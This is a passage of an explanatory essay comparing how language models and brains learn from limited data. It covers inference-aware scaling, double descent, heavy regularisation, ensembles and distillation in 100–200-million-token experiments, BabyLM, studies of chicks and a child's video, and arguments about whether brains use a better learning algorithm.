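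A company can usually get more training text, but its model uses compute every time someone runs it. Reading or generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of what training takes per token. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and handles U tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is 6ND + 2NU. Use therefore takes as much compute as training once U reaches three times D. Adding parameters increases the compute for both training and use, while adding training text increases only the compute for training.

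Developers who expect heavy use can reduce total compute by training a smaller model on more text. Sardana and colleagues give the example of a company that plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to handle two trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough extra text to match its quality would cut the company's total compute by 17%. For a 30-billion-parameter model expected to handle ten trillion tokens, the best choice is a model less than half the size trained on 2.8 times as much text, which saves 28%.

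This works only if small models keep improving with more text. Sardana and colleagues found that they do, and saw no sign of the limit that some researchers had suspected. Their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones were still improving at the highest ratios tested. The improvement was slower than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios would predict, so the Chinchilla constants overstate the gains from very long training.

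Developers have nevertheless gone well past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues note that many models in use were trained this way, although researchers usually study scaling at the optimal ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Kim and colleagues describe about 2,000 as current practice for models that have to be cheap to run. By the published Chinchilla formula, the Llama model would have an avoidable loss of about 0.26, close to Chinchilla's 0.25. Training it took slightly more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it takes almost nine times less.

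Mixture-of-experts models give developers another way to limit the compute needed to run a large model, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, but the figure is about 400 if we count only the parameters it uses for a given token.

An animal has no reason to reduce the computation per use in this way, because its brain serves only one body and learns while it works. Each fixation of its eyes is both a use and a training example. A company, by contrast, can train a model once and run copies for millions of people, so the model can process far more tokens in use than it learned from.

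## Training large networks on little data

An animal learns from a fixed amount of experience, so the value of extra synapses depends on whether adding parameters helps when the data stays the same. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this in language models by limiting the training text to 100 or 200 million tokens, about what a child in a talkative family hears in six to twelve years, and then adding parameters and compute. Larger networks learned more from the same text than smaller ones, but only with much stronger regularisation than developers normally use. Most of the improvement came at ratios of parameters to data well below the brain's.

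### The case against extra parameters

A network overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that don't hold for new data. Suppose ten measurements lie along a straight line, apart from small random errors. A line has only two adjustable numbers, so it misses most of the points slightly, but it predicts an eleventh measurement well. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all ten points, errors included, but it usually swings far from the line between them. Researchers check for overfitting by measuring the validation loss, which is the model's loss on data kept out of training.

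Large networks can succeed even though, by this reasoning, a network with thousands of parameters per example should fail. In the conversation that AIhub published, Hinton described a finding that makes this success even stranger. If someone replaces the correct answers in the training data with random ones, a big enough network can still learn them all, so it has room to memorise every example. Given the correct answers, the same network finds the real pattern and does well on new examples.

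Large networks can generalize from little data partly because overfitting is often worst when a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Belkin and colleagues described this in 2019, and later that year Nakkiran and colleagues found it in deep networks for images and translation.

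A simple model shows where the peak comes from. It predicts a number by multiplying each of its p inputs by a weight and adding up the results, and it learns from n examples whose answers contain random noise with a variance of 1. Assume the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. If p is smaller than n, the noise adds an average squared error of p/(n − p − 1) to predictions on new examples. If p is larger than n, many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest weights, and the noise then adds n/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, the results are:

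| Number of weights | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

When a network with close to 100 weights is trained on 100 examples, there is almost no choice about how to fit them, so the weights have to take extreme values to reproduce the noise. With a million weights, the brain's ratio of 10,000 per example, each weight needs to change only slightly, and the noise hardly affects a new prediction.

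However, noise is only one source of error. In this example, a model with more weights than data points recovers only about n/p of the true pattern, so the model with a million weights learns a ten-thousandth of it. Its predictions are harmless mainly because they are nearly all close to zero. Extra parameters help only if they capture some of the true pattern as well as spreading out the noise. Real data are easier to learn from because some patterns matter far more than others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and a few broad shapes account for much of the difference between one picture and another. A large network can learn these strong patterns and spread the noise over the many weak ones.

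Regularisation can remove the peak. Weight decay, the most common method, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. This prevents the extreme values that cause high error near 100 weights. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work on regression which predicts that error falls steadily as the model grows if the amount of regularisation is the best one for each size.

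### Half a billion parameters for handwritten digits

Hinton attributed the success of his digit network, which had about 8,000 parameters per training image, to early stopping. Early stopping normally means ending training before a network starts to overfit, but in this case the learning mostly stops by itself.

In a network that outputs probabilities, the error signal from each training example is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives the right answer. An untrained digit classifier gives the right digit a probability of about 0.1, so the difference is 0.9. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the difference is 0.01 and the signal is 90 times weaker. A very large network soon reaches that point, and the remaining signal does little to make it fit the quirks of individual images.

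Hinton called this theory "very simple", and it doesn't explain why the network finds the real patterns before the accidental ones. He guessed that the real ones are easier to learn, but said it would be very nice to understand properly why large networks find them.

The theory fits digits better than text. An image of a digit almost always determines its label, so a network can get every training image right by learning what digits look like. But by the corrected Chinchilla formula, even a perfect language model would typically give the correct next token a probability of only about 16%. A language model that gives every training token a probability near 1 has memorised the text. Its training won't stop by itself at the right moment, so language is a harder test of whether a large network can learn from little data.

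### The 200-million-token experiment

The most thorough test of this kind comes from Kim and colleagues at Stanford, who asked how low the loss could go when training on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. They were interested in the future of AI development, because the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%.

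The first experiments used the usual methods for a shortage of text, training for more epochs and using a bigger model. Both helped only up to a point. A model with 300 million parameters improved for several epochs and then started to overfit. Increasing the parameters from 150 million to 1.4 billion lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

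They then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the two largest models needed 3.2, about 30 times more. At their learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, so a weight that received no gradient from the data would take about 6,900 steps to halve, compared with about 220 steps at 3.2.

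With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, including the step to 1.4 billion parameters. That model had seven parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. The results fitted a simple formula, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

The loss approaches 3.43 as the number of parameters goes to infinity. Doubling the parameters roughly halves the gap between the loss and 3.43, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it cuts the parameter term by only about 21%.

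The formula suggests that larger networks do better, but that the benefit soon runs out. It gives a loss of about 3.47 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, already within 0.04 of the limit. A network with the brain's ratio would need two trillion parameters for the same text, and the formula puts its loss less than 0.0001 above the limit, so the extra parameters would help only slightly. This is a long extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers to only four sizes of model. The estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 when they repeated the training with different random seeds, but that doesn't test whether the curve keeps its shape at a thousand times the size.

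### Many networks instead of one

A better use of extra parameters was to train several networks on the same text and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. The limit for ensembles of ever more networks was 3.34.

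Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Suppose a network can recognise most cats by their ears or by their whiskers. Once it has learned to use the ears, it gets most of the training pictures right, so further training teaches it little about whiskers. Another network may happen to learn the whiskers instead, so the two together recognise more cats than either does alone. On this account, a single large network has enough parameters to learn both features, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so.

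Ensembles worked best when each network trained for more epochs, and with less weight decay, than was best for a single network. Each network overfitted somewhat, but averaging cancelled out many of the errors. This lowered the limit for the 300-million-parameter networks to 3.27. Larger networks did better still, and the estimated limit as both the size and the number of networks grow was 3.17.

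| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Estimated data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, best result | 3.75 | none |
| One regularised network, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks, unlimited number | 3.34 | – |
| Ensemble, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

A data saving of 5.17 times means that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in the amount of text because loss falls slowly as data increases. Kim and colleagues estimated that loss would level off at about 1.9 with unlimited text. Going from 3.75 to 3.17 removes nearly a third of the loss above that floor. In their fits, the loss above the floor is proportional to about D^-0.23, where D is the amount of data, so reducing it that much takes about five times as much data.

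The figure of 5.17 is for an infinite number of infinitely large networks, which nobody can train, so it is estimated from several fitted curves. The measured savings were smaller. The single network with 1.4 billion parameters achieved a saving of 2.09 times, close to its limit of 2.29. The best ensemble that was trained, five networks of that size, achieved 3.75 times with seven billion parameters in total, or 35 per token.

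Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and estimated savings of more than five times at each size. The fitted curves for the different recipes had nearly the same exponents and floors, which would make the saving constant at any amount of text. A constant saving would matter to developers, but their training sets are about ten thousand times larger than the largest one tested.

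### Smaller networks that keep the gain

A large number of parameters may be more important during learning than afterwards. Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks and used it to generate new text. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of the real and generated text, a method called distillation. The ensemble reached a loss of 3.32 and the distilled network reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of the same size trained without distillation. The distilled network therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of its parameters.

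More surprisingly, the method also worked when the teacher was a single network no larger than the student. The student's loss was about 3.43, the same as the estimated lowest loss for an ordinary regularised network of any size. The generated text can't contain facts missing from the original 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect combines its own way of fitting the data with its teacher's, like a small ensemble.

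These students have only 1.5 parameters per token, but a small network can hold most of what a big ensemble has learned. This weakens the argument that a learner needs many parameters per token to be data-efficient. However, the teacher must be trained first, and the eight-network teacher had 12 parameters per token.

The models with lower loss also did better on multiple-choice tests of everyday physics and school science. The best ensemble beat the best model trained in the usual way by about 9% on average, and the best student beat an ordinary network of the same size by about 7%.

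The group also tried the approach on a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. An ensemble of eight such models, trained further on four billion tokens of mathematical text, scored 40.6% on average on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. This comparison overstates the benefit of ensembling, because the model with more data used another group's settings. With four billion tokens, training on smaller batches raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and ensembling later added 4.8 points. Weight decay didn't help, so heavy regularisation doesn't always help when new data are scarce.

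### A contest to learn from 100 million tokens

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs turned the same problem into a public contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Everyone gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. The name contrasts with "speedruns", contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Several tracks have time limits of up to two hours, and an unlimited track allows a week on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

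Q Labs' starting entry had 2.7 billion parameters, or 27 per token. For regularisation, it used heavy weight decay and dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's signals at each training step. With too little regularisation, a network with 1.4 billion parameters beat the one with 2.7 billion, but with enough, the larger network won. This supports the main finding of Kim and colleagues at a higher ratio of parameters to tokens, with a different training algorithm and a different collection of web text.

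Entrants quickly improved on the loss of 3.402. On 19 March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens had matched a standard model trained on a billion. Each network in the ensemble had 1.8 billion parameters, and together they had 18 billion, or 180 per training token. By 23 April the unlimited record was 3.001, from a larger ensemble that took 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times the chip time of the starting entry.

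*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the loss again in June, to 2.987, with far fewer separate training runs. The learning rate rises sharply every two epochs and then falls, and at the end of each cycle the program saves a copy of the network, called a snapshot. The sharp rise pushes the weights away from the solution they had reached, so the next snapshot fits the data a little differently. After the first few cycles, each snapshot is also trained to match the previous one's probabilities. Finally, the program chooses how much weight to give each snapshot's predictions, using a small amount of text that none of them trained on.

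Mandal and colleagues measure data savings against a reference set of ordinary models trained on 100 million to two billion tokens. The savings below come from comparing their reported results for networks of 1.8 billion parameters with this reference set.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Parameters per token | Loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one epoch | 18 | 3.802 | 2.3 times |
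| One network, four epochs | 18 | 3.365 | 4 times |
| Eight separate networks, 32 epochs each | 144 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| 128 snapshots, 256 epochs in total | 2,300 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| Up to 256 snapshots, 960 epochs in total | up to 4,600 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

Q Labs' tenfold saving is relative to a reference model with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens, which a single modern network easily beats in one epoch. Kim and colleagues compared their ensembles with a much stronger baseline, a recipe that already used repeated epochs and the best network size. The tenfold saving therefore doesn't mean that Q Labs' ensemble was twice as data-efficient as the best one from Kim and colleagues.

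Adding parameters by using more snapshots also helps little. Going from eight networks to 128 snapshots multiplies the number of parameters by 16 but raises the saving only from 10 times to 12 times. Mandal and colleagues found that 16, 32 or 64 snapshots did almost as well as 128. Snapshots of the same network are more alike than networks trained separately, so 128 of them hold far less information than one would expect from the number of parameters.

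A single network can do well with far fewer parameters. According to Q Labs, a network with 1.4 billion parameters, or 14 per token, held the one-hour record in early April with a loss of 3.227. Measured against the same reference, that is a saving of about 5.7 times.

These data savings take a lot of computation. Over 960 epochs, the networks process 96 billion tokens, about 75 times the 1.29 billion that an ordinary model would need to match them in a single epoch. Each token also takes more than twice the usual computation, because the network runs ten of its 30 layers five times. This repetition adds depth without adding parameters.

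The gains carried over to other tests. The ensemble with the lowest loss averaged 66% on three sets of science and everyday-physics questions, compared with 39% for the reference models trained on the same amount of text and 68% for those trained on 20 times as much.

### Language learning on a child's budget

Slowrun networks can reread their text hundreds of times, which no child does. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest for language researchers, comes closer to human conditions. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, mostly from sources such as children's conversations, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. Wilcox et al. (2025) report that models in the first round learned a good deal of grammar, though not in a way that resembles human learning.

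The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge capped training at ten epochs for the 2025 round. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that dozens or hundreds of repetitions of the data are implausible for a child, and that such repetition had given teams with more compute an advantage the year before. The organisers' own models for the larger track had about 120 million parameters and, judging by their training schedule, a training set of about 160 million tokens, which is about 0.75 parameters per token. Their models for the smaller track had about two parameters per token.

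The best entries mostly changed how the model learned instead of making it bigger. Many teams tried putting the text in a helpful order, as a school curriculum does, but new designs and training objectives worked better. One winner learned by restoring corrupted text, and another learned partly from a larger model's feedback. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner among general language systems in the 10-million-word track hid words from the model and changed which ones it hid as training went on. Charpentier and colleagues found no consistent link between the amount of compute and the results.

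The organisers tried to test the models by putting instructions or examples in the prompt, but found the training data too small for the models to learn reliably this way. They cite earlier research in which the circuits for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A person who listened and read at the highest rates for eighty years would take in about 2.3 billion, yet children can follow a new example long before that.

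The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) tested models built to the round's rules, including some that learned how to divide words into tokens. The best of these chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 78% of the time, compared with 75% for a standard model and 50% for guessing.

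The same model did much worse on questions about the world. It scored 55% on a test of basic knowledge, where guessing gives 50%, and 22% on a test of tracking which objects were in which box, where guessing gives 20%. A hundred million words seem to be enough for a small network to learn much of English grammar, but not what the sentences are about. Children learn about the world partly by seeing and handling things, so comparing the network with them doesn't show that a better algorithm could do so from words alone.

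BabyLM is better evidence about training methods than about network size, because its models have about one parameter per token and its cap on epochs limits how much a very large network could learn from the text.

### Learning from fewer attempts

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, is a test case outside language. Training data is often scarce because every attempt takes time. Researchers used small networks for years because larger ones often learned worse.

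In 2024, Nauman and colleagues published BRO ("bigger, regularised, optimistic"), an algorithm that learns to control simulated bodies. It enlarges the network that estimates future reward to about five million parameters. BRO prevents the larger network from overfitting to its early experience by using weight decay, keeping the signals between layers at a steady size, and occasionally resetting the weights to random values. It outperformed leading algorithms across 40 tasks and was the first algorithm of its type to control simulated dogs and humanoids nearly as well as possible.

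Training on such tasks usually lasts about a million steps, which gives around five parameters per step. Besides using a larger network, BRO also improves exploration by favouring actions that might turn out well. Still, it suggests that large networks with strong regularisation can reduce the experience a learner needs, even when the data come from the learner's own actions.

### Distance from the brain's ratio

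The experiments cover a wide range of ratios, but the highest ones come from ensembles or from a very easy task.

| Learner | Data points | Parameters | Parameters per data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM organisers' model | 160 million tokens | 120 million | 0.75 |
| BRO's reward network | 1 million steps | 5 million | 5 |
| Largest single network of Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | 1.4 billion | 7 |
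| Best ensemble of Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | 7 billion | 35 |
| March ensemble of Q Labs | 100 million tokens | 18 billion | 180 |
| 128 snapshots of Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 230 billion | 2,300 |
| Hinton's digit network | 60,000 images | 500 million | 8,000 |
| Human brain | 10 billion fixations | 100 trillion | 10,000 |

The ratio for an ensemble is not quite comparable with the ratio for a brain, because a brain's synapses belong to one connected network. Each network in Q Labs' ensemble had only 18 parameters per token and was connected to the others only by the training signal that passed from one to the next. Some of a brain's synapses may act like an ensemble, if different groups of neurons learn the same thing in different ways, but nobody knows how many.

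The gap between these networks' ratio of parameters to data and the brain's also depends on how much data a fixation contains. If a fixation counts as one token, the brain's ratio is more than a thousand times that of the largest single network of Kim and colleagues. If it counts as a thousand tokens, the brain has about ten synapses per token, close to their network's seven parameters per token. In that case, these experiments have largely tested the brain's ratio, and it worked well with enough regularisation.

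The savings are small compared with the gap between models and people. A recent model trains on at least 30,000 times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, so even a 13-fold saving would leave a gap of more than 2,000-fold. The best Slowrun ensemble, trained on about as many words as a child in a talkative family hears in six years, correctly answers only about half of a set of easy school science questions, most of which have four options.

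It is also uncertain whether the savings would hold for much more data. Q Labs chose 100 million tokens because radical ideas are cheap to try at that scale, and leaves open whether the winning methods work at larger ones. The networks also differ from brains in how often they repeat their data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that up to four epochs were nearly as good as new text and that the gains then shrank quickly. Kim and colleagues got their best single-network results with 8 to 16 epochs, and Mandal and colleagues trained each of their networks for well over a hundred. Even with replay during sleep, a brain can't revisit everything it has seen a hundred times. No one has measured how much a very large network can learn from a single pass over a small amount of data with the best possible regularisation.

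The most direct test of Gwern Branwen's hypothesis that extreme overparameterisation itself makes brains generalise well would be to train a single language model with the brain's ratio of parameters to data. With 200 million tokens, the model would have two trillion parameters, and eight epochs would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 6% of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The main obstacles are the memory needed for so many weights and the many trial runs needed to find the right regularisation. The formula from Kim and colleagues predicts a loss of 3.43, hardly lower than that of their network with 1.4 billion parameters. A much lower loss would be the first good evidence for the hypothesis.

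## What the contrast implies about learning algorithms

Strong regularisation lets large networks learn as much from 100 million tokens as ordinary ones learn from a billion or so, but people still manage with thousands of times fewer words than a language model gets. It is tempting to conclude that brains have a learning algorithm of their own. The argument goes like this:

1. People become competent from little data.
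2. They do so with a very large number of synapses per data point.
3. Ordinary gradient descent would fail with so many parameters and so little data.
4. Brains therefore use a different learning algorithm.

People learn language from very little text and speech. But experiments don't support the claim that ordinary training fails with many parameters and few examples, so the conclusion needs other evidence.

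### Estimates of the human advantage

Recent estimates of the gap range from a few hundredfold to a millionfold. The highest comes from Feng and colleagues, who compare the 10 to 100 million words that children get in early development with training sets of 1 to 10 trillion words.

The gap is smaller for small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tests two open language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, each trained on about 230 billion words. It assumes that a 13-year-old has encountered 50 to 200 million words, so the models were trained on between 1,200 and 4,600 times as many. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) gives a wider range for the same age, 100 million to a billion words, and a billion would reduce the gap to a factor of about 230.

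These ratios compare how much data each learner received, which is a poor guide to how much it needed. After 230 billion words, Pythia-160m picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 74% of the time and Pythia-410m 80%. Models built to the BabyLM contest's rules have scored 75% to 78% on the same kind of test after 100 million words. For this skill, a transformer needs far less text than Pythia had.

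As in the BabyLM contest, knowledge of the world is harder to learn than grammar. When Feng and colleagues trained a network on all their recordings of 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens, it scored 67% on a grammar test but 50%, no better than guessing, on a test of everyday knowledge. A child in a quiet home has heard about that many words by the age of two and a half and knows a good deal about cups, dogs and doors, but has also seen and touched them.

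### Why children get faster at learning words

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) studied how the gap changes as children grow, using parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. An hour of speech adds the same amount of evidence at any age if κ is 1, and adds more at later ages if κ is higher.

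The best-fitting values of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. At 24 months, the chance is 53% if κ is 10.6 but less than 7% if κ is 1. Children may hear "book" thousands of times before they first say it, but a few years later they can learn "ibex" from a handful of mentions at the zoo.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, which are standard small transformers, on 500,000 to 24 million words of speech to children. The largest amount is roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models κ was about 1. Each doubling of the text removed the same share of the remaining avoidable loss, as the scaling laws predict, whereas in children that share rose with age.

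He suggests that the difference arises because children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and because children use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. He doubts that parents' speech explains it, because parents don't usually match their language closely to a child's level, and giving models simpler text first hasn't made them learn better.

Fitting a model to parents' reports can't separate these causes, because age and experience increase together. The reports also count only words that a child says, so better control of the mouth and tongue would look like faster learning. Even so, the result suggests where brains and transformers might differ. If children speed up by reasoning from what they know, their synapses could follow the same learning rule at one year old as at three, and the improvement would come from what the network of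 neurons does with each sentence.

### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

Comparing learners is easier when they get the same data. Newborn chicks are useful for this because a researcher can control everything they see. In an earlier experiment, Justin Wood hatched chicks in the dark and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a shape rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks tended to stay near the familiar object for all 11 new ranges of angles.

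In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine. They moved a virtual chick through them and recorded 80,000 small images of what it would have seen in each of the experiment's four versions. They then trained vision transformers on these images without labels. The networks learned to give similar outputs for frames less than a third of a second apart, because successive views usually show the same thing.

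To test a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained one extra layer to tell the two objects apart using the network's output. The networks did as well as the chicks or better. They also matched the chicks when the extra layer learned from one range of angles and had to classify the other 11 ranges. Another type of vision transformer, which learned by filling in hidden parts of a video, matched the chicks too. Convolutional networks did 7.3% better than the first type of transformer.

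The chicks and the network learned from different amounts of data. The network trained on 80,000 images, equal to a little over two hours of looking at ten images a second, and went through them 100 times. The researchers estimate that a chick's brain learns from about 430,000 images on its first day, if it learns from ten a second and sleeps half the time. In a week it would get about three million, far more than the network's distinct images but less than half of the eight million the network processed in total.

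The network also had help that the chicks did not, because its extra layer learned from 11,000 labelled images, including pictures of the unfamiliar object. Without labels, the network did better than chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks. Telling two objects apart is also a small part of what a chick can do. Still, the experiment shows that a transformer with no built-in knowledge of space or objects can learn to recognise one object from an animal's own first views of it.

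### A year and a half of one child's video

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, ran a similar test with words. They used 61 hours of recordings from a head-mounted camera that a child wore for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking time and provided 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks.

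The model had one network for images and another for sentences. Training moved the two networks' outputs closer together when an image and a sentence came from the same moment, and further apart when they didn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar outputs. In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures.

| Model | Frames from the child's video, 22 words | Plain pictures of objects, 64 words |
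|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Trained on the child's video with remarks shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with captions | 66.7% | 99.4% |

OpenAI's CLIP was trained on about 10,000 times as many pairs of images and text, but was only five points better on the child's own video. Brenden Lake, who led the study, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise usefully from less input than they get. The second test weakens his point, because the model trained on the child's video did poorly on most of the plain pictures, although it did better than guessing on 58 of the 64 words. It had learned what a ball looks like in one family's home, but much less about balls in general. Two-year-olds can usually name a ball in a picture book, although they have had a hundred times more hours of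 experience than the model.

Vong and colleagues also estimate that one direct label was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech. Parents sometimes point at a thing and name it, so a few clear examples may account for much of a child's word learning.

Both experiments suggest that gradient descent can learn some early abilities from the data an animal or a child gets, with no special algorithm. Neither experiment tests later abilities, such as following a new explanation, where people seem to be furthest ahead of neural networks.

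### Many parameters and few examples

The second step of the argument, that people learn with very many synapses per data point, depends on how many data points a fixation counts as. If each fixation counts as a thousand tokens, the brain's ratio is no higher than ratios researchers have already tested with good results.

Ordinary training also works better at a high ratio of parameters to data than the argument assumes. Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2, with 39 million and 124 million parameters, partly to check whether the larger one would overfit. On all 20 families' speech, the larger network had over 40 parameters per token and scored 67% on grammar, compared with 63% for the smaller one. On the speech of a single family, it had nearly 900 parameters per token on average, and both sizes learned little, scoring about 55%. In the chick experiment too, networks of different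 sizes improved at almost the same rate as the number of training images increased.

A fairer claim is that a network trained in the ordinary way would learn less than a person does from the same experience. This is likely but untested, because no one has recorded everything a person sees and hears in twenty years.

Even if the claim is true, "algorithm" could mean the rule that changes each synapse, what the learner is trying to predict, or the design of the network. Changing the design can help without a new rule. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that transformers learned language better when their memory for earlier words faded as a person's does. The main experiments used 10 million words, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. People may also learn faster because they inherit useful structure or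 choose what to look at, and neither requires a different rule for changing synapses.

Nobody has yet found a learning rule in the brain that is better than backpropagation. Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, starting with the psychologist Donald Hebb's in 1949, and that all of them have done worse than backpropagation or at best about the same.

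### Hinton's opposite conclusion

Geoffrey Hinton did more than almost anyone to popularize backpropagation, and for decades he wanted to know how the brain could do something similar. By 2022 he was beginning to think that it probably doesn't, as he told Stephen Hanson in a conversation that AIhub published. In 2023 he came to think that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does.

In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Geoffrey Hinton argued that language models had at most a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. By his numbers, GPT-4 holds tens of thousands of times more knowledge per connection than a brain. He said that perhaps "it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

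Branwen raises the same puzzle with GPT-3, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as a brain has synapses. If brains stored knowledge as densely as GPT-3 does, a person could store about a thousand times as much as GPT-3, and it is hard to imagine what all that knowledge would be.

There are some good objections to Hinton's argument. Questions in text don't test whether someone can recognise a friend's walk, find the way across a city or catch a ball, and much of the brain is probably used for such skills. Many synapses may also duplicate one another, while a network avoids duplication by sharing weights. And a model may know more than a person simply because it has read more.

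Hinton gives a reason for that last difference. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, he called AI a better form of intelligence because copies of the same network can share what they learn. A thousand copies can each train on different text, compute weight changes, and average them, so that every copy learns from all the text. With a trillion weights, each exchange passes on about a trillion bits. A sentence passes perhaps a hundred bits from one person to another, so he thinks copies are billions of times better at sharing than people are.

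Parallel training is a strong explanation for why models can know so much, but it weakens the case that their learning rule is better than the brain's. If thousands of copies read the internet in parallel and combined what they learned, the resulting model would know more than any person even if each copy learned less from every page than a person would. The remaining evidence for a better learning rule is that so much knowledge fits into a trillion weights.

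### Packing knowledge and extracting it

Both views could be right, because storing a lot of knowledge in few connections is a different ability from learning a lot from few experiences. The table estimates both abilities for a person and for a trillion-parameter model, using Zheng and Meister's upper limit on what a person can take in over a century and assuming that training fills the model's capacity.

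| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Information stored | 30 billion bits | 3.6 trillion bits |
| Connections | 164 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Bits per connection | 0.0002 | 3.6 |
| Tokens of language in training or in a lifetime | 2.3 billion | 30 trillion |
| Bits per token | 13 | 0.12 |

The model stores about 20,000 times more bits per connection than the person, who stores about 100 times more bits per token. But the person's bits came from all the senses, so dividing them by words alone overstates the person's advantage. If we count eye fixations instead, the advantage disappears once each fixation is equivalent to more than about 50 tokens.

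A network trained on 30 tokens per weight has to use the same weights for many things, so it needs a method that adjusts them all together until thousands of facts and patterns fit without interfering with one another. Backpropagation does this well. A learner with thousands of synapses per data point can store a new experience in little-used synapses, but it has to work out from one or two examples what will still be true next time.

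A learner can also store information without understanding it. Branwen notes that a model like GPT-3 can memorise pages of text after training on them once, which most people can't do without special techniques. In that narrow sense, models already learn more than people from a single exposure. People are better at drawing general lessons from a few examples, but a count of bits doesn't measure this ability.

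### Synapses as protection against forgetting

The brain may need its many synapses to keep memories that it can't refresh. A language model's training text usually comes in random order, so a model that starts to forget French soon gets more French text. But a person may study French at school and then hear none for ten years, while every new experience changes synapses, including some that store old memories.

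Stefano Fusi and colleagues have studied how long a memory survives this. Suppose a memory is a random pattern of changes across N synapses, some stronger and some weaker, and each synapse has only two strengths. When a new memory arrives, each synapse takes on the strength it calls for with probability q. A memory is readable as long as the match between the synapses and its original pattern, the signal, is larger than the match one would expect by chance, the noise. After t newer memories, the ratio of signal to noise is about:

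q × √N × e^(−qt)

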